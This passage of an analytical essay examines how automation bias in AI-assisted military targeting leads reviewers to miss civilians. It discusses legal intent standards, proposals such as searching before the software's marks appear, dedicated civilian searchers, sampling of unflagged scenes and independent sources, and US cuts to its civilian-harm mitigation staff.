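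The Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A person is guilty of intentionally attacking civilians only if they know the targets are civilians and mean to attack them. An officer who honestly believes the false label on the farm truck does not meet this requirement, even if the mistake is unreasonable, although a court may take an absurd mistake as a sign that the officer is lying.

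The Statute has a separate crime of causing clearly excessive incidental harm. That crime requires the attacker to have actually judged the harm excessive, and the launcher officer made no judgment about people he or she had not seen.

Looser standards cover more cases. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both accept recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and taking it anyway. An officer who watched the men load pipes, doubted the label, and still approved the strike might be reckless. But automation bias can keep an officer from noticing the risk as well as the mistake, and an officer who felt no doubt would probably not be reckless.

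Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Where national law makes negligence enough for a war crime, it could cover both the officer who never opened the footage and the one who overlooked people in plain view. The UN investigators based their finding about Minab on the failure to verify the target, and they seem to have applied a broader standard than the one Coco finds in the Statute.

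Prosecuting the commander instead is also difficult. Command responsibility normally requires subordinates who committed crimes, and analysts without the necessary intent committed none.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider an offence based on negligence, or even one requiring no fault, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes, in the hope that operators would take more care. Coco cites early experiments in which accountability reduced automation bias, but accepts that the finding is disputed. Accountability had no significant effect on Mosier's pilots. The threat of prosecution could also make people more reluctant to overrule a machine, as the radiologists may have been when they expected the AI's result to stay on file.

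Coco also proposes making operators explain in full why they approved a target. This could expose an unchecked label, but it would help with omissions only if operators also had to explain how they had searched for civilians.

### Searching before the marks appear

A targeting system could show the reviewer the plain image first, have them mark every person and vehicle, and only then add the software's boxes. During the first search, the reviewer would not stop early because of a box or take a lack of boxes to mean that nothing is there.

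The most relevant evidence comes from the US Army simulation, in which students noticed 28% of civilians with an aid that pointed to enemies and 45% without it. Searching the scene before seeing the machine's marks might recover much of that difference. But the experiment only compared having the aid with not having it, so it did not test delaying the marks.

The Milan study of radiologists tested the order, which hardly affected how often they followed altered advice. But that result combines misses and false alarms, and it concerns what people did after the advice appeared. So searching first may help a reviewer notice a blurred figure in the shade, but the reviewer may still dismiss it when the software draws no box there. To guard against this, the system could keep the reviewer's marks on the nomination until somebody gives a reason for removing them.

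If reviewers search before they see the machine's boxes, they must search every scene in full, and they may hurry because they know the boxes will follow. The Army students also found fewer enemies without the aid.

### A person who looks only for civilians

If someone else did the search, confirming a launcher would no longer compete with looking around it. Unlike the second crew member in Skitka's experiment, a dedicated searcher would have no other work and would not need to see the software's marks.

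In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, the reviewer who caught 60% of misclassified targets approved 796 strikes, including 20 on sites where unmarked civilians were visible. If a searcher spent five minutes on each approved strike and found the civilians at 12 of those 20 sites, the search would take about 66 hours, or five and a half hours for each strike prevented.

The United States recently had staff who did something similar. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response led to a research and training centre, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, the programme also placed advisers at every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations. They tried to understand daily life in combat zones, and in some cases acted as a "red team" that argued against strikes,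 according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders in early 2025 how far to cut the programme, nine chose the smallest cut offered and two asked for none. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, so its leaders apparently thought these staff helped prevent errors of commission as well as omission. Their opinion is some evidence, because they had worked with the staff, but nobody has published a comparison of strikes with and without the staff's advice.

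Hegseth cut the programme much further than the commanders wanted. The figures for the centre come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), and the others from Defense One.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |
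| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |

The Intercept puts Central Command's earlier team at ten people, which may be the number of filled positions. Central Command had told Hegseth it needed at least nine.

Most of the system still formally exists, and federal law still requires a civilian-casualty policy and the centre. But the DoD Inspector General found in May 2026 that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the 2025 deadline, although seven had been mostly complete that February. The steering committee had stopped meeting, and the department might no longer be complying with its own policy.

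The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, did not accept the inspector's call for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. But in April he proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff across all the regional commands. Defense One reported in August that this partial revival could happen soon.

Other Western governments have continued to work on protecting civilians. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that a multinational group on the issue met at NATO headquarters in September, and that the United States, which co-founded the effort, sent no delegation.

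The programme cost about $80 million a year. The first month of the Iran war averaged roughly 430 targets a day. At that pace, a five-minute search of each target would take 36 hours of work a day, which three people on 12-hour shifts could do. Central Command's earlier team was large enough for this, but its one remaining member could not have kept up.

### Checking a sample of unflagged scenes

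A dedicated searcher who works only from nominations will never see what the software failed to nominate. A unit could estimate how much it is missing by having someone thoroughly search a random sample of the scenes with no nominations.

The invented civilian detector left 885 scenes unflagged at its strict setting, and 30 of them contained civilians. A thorough search of 100 of these unflagged scenes, chosen at random, should find civilians in three or four. That protects only a few people directly, but it lets the unit estimate how many scenes with civilians the detector missed in total. Finding three would suggest about 27 among all 885, although the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 75.

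Finding no missed targets in a small sample can be misleading. If a search of n random scenes finds none, the unit can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3/n of all scenes contain one. At that confidence, 100 scenes without a miss rule out rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such scenes, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes per scene.

The checkers also need better evidence than the reviewers had. A hospital that samples negative scans can take a biopsy, which usually shows whether the scan missed disease. A second look at the same video cannot reveal a family indoors, so some of the sampled cases would need longer surveillance or, after a strike, a visit to the site.

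Sampling would also give reviewers feedback they rarely get. Showing them the previous month's misses might make them more careful. Manzey's student participants became more careful after seeing an aid fail, but no one seems to have tried this kind of feedback with targeting staff.

The Pentagon is now poorly placed to find what the machine missed, because it has abandoned the database it was building to track civilian harm. The Intercept reports that in May, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents.

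### Showing what nobody has looked at

On many screens, a patch of ground without a box could mean that the software searched it and found nobody, that no sensor covered it, or that a roof or trees blocked the view. A display could shade these areas differently and show when each was last observed. The officer in the launcher case would then know whether the empty space by the wall was evidence that nobody was there.

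*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2022 plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Center of Excellence later helped develop a Maven tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment. But a map of where civilians probably are can hide gaps in its own data, so it would still need a layer that marks what nobody has observed.

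A warning alone may achieve little. Clinicians in Jabbour's study still missed more conditions when the software displayed a notice that it was deferring to them than when they worked without AI. In a town, the shading would also cover nearly every building, and people tend to ignore a warning that is always present. The warning would probably need to be combined with a rule, such as a minimum number of hours of observation before a strike on a house.

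The law leaves room for such a rule. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian and that a house is not in military use, but it does not presume that somebody is at home. Showing officers the gaps in observation could also make recklessness easier to prove, because an officer who approves a strike after learning that nobody has watched the house has been told of the risk.

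### A second, independent source

A second source helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an account of a fictional strike, shows how easily a file can look better supported than it is. An analyst has an intercepted text message, social media posts, phone contacts and camera sightings that all point to a man called Christo. But software translated the message and the posts, the analyst cannot read the originals, and the duty translator is unavailable. A weakness in that software could corrupt two of the four kinds of evidence.

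The right rule for combining sources depends on what they are used to find. Suppose two independent sources each mistake 10% of civilian sites for military ones. If an attack requires both to agree, only 1% of civilian sites will pass. But if each source recognises 90% of real targets, both will recognise only 81%, so the unit will miss more real targets.

A detection of civilians by either source should be enough to hold fire. Two independent sources that each detect civilians in 70% of occupied scenes will together detect them in 91%. If each also raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, the combined false alarm rate is nearly 10%. Real sources miss the same people more often than independent ones would, since a person in deep shade is hard for both a detector and an analyst to see.

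The Minab strike is the clearest military case for checking a second source, because a current commercial image or a public map would have contradicted the database. New software may make such checks quicker. The Center of Excellence's prototype AI assistant for analysing the civilian environment cut the time to produce an assessment by 97% in an Army exercise. But if the assistant draws on the same outdated record as the target nomination, its check will not be independent and it will repeat the mistake.

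### A last look before release

A strike can be approved hours before a weapon is ready, and a family may arrive in the meantime. The reviewer made no error in that case, and only a later check can detect the change. A person who watches live video without the machine's detection boxes, and whose only task is to report anyone near the target, could alert the commander to people whose presence triggers the duty to cancel the attack.

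Some systems allow an attack to be stopped very late. Coco notes that a Patriot operator can abort an engagement while the interceptor is in flight. But a late review is not enough by itself, since staff would normally have looked at the Minab compound again in the final day or two before the strike. Reviewers also need current imagery and a specific question to answer, such as whether anything at the site has changed since the record was made.

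It also needs a sensor over the target, and sensors may be scarce or vulnerable to enemy fire. A cruise missile can take an hour or more to arrive, so even a look at the moment of launch can be out of date by the time it hits.

### Would a machine find more civilians?

Unaided people also miss many civilians, as Khan's files and the Army simulation both show. Targeting moves too fast for staff to read all the available data, but software can search it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir tool that scans unstructured data for signs of civilians, though the description comes largely from the company and reports no measured reduction in harm.

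Suppose a detector finds 70% of civilians, and a reviewer who works with its marks notices 28% of those it misses. Together they find about 78%. If the reviewer searches before seeing the marks and notices 45% of those the detector misses, they find about 84%. A person working alone would find only 45% of all civilians, so in this example adding the detector makes far more difference than changing the order of the search.

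These numbers come from different tasks and depend on the assumption that the person and the machine tend to miss different people. They suggest that militaries should build civilian detectors and also have people search first. If the software marks only enemies, the reviewer's own search is the only protection, so it matters much more whether that search finds 45% or 28%.

### Is there time to search?

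Targeting software has already saved much time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a 20-person Army team using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Admiral Cooper said in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. If software cuts the preparation of a target from three hours to three minutes, adding a ten-minute search for civilians still leaves preparation almost 14 times as fast as before. Commanders who say there is no time for the search may mean that they have used the saved time to strike more targets.

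The Minab compound had been in American databases for years, and it posed no sudden threat that ruled out a ten-minute check. The objection is much stronger for a launcher that is about to fire, because waiting could also get people killed. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute. Most of these changes are impossible in a minute, and the law's standard of feasibility allows for that. In such cases people have to do the useful work in advance, by keeping maps current and learning the sensors' blind spots.

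Deadlines can also come from the machine. In Airwars' fictional strike, the automated translation of Christo's message contains the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. The analyst then has only three minutes to review the evidence, and skips some of it. If a real system worked this way, a false cue could leave the analyst too little time to discover that it was false. Requiring a person to confirm the emergency from another source before the countdown starts would keep an unconfirmed cue from setting the deadline, but it would also delay the response to a real emergency.
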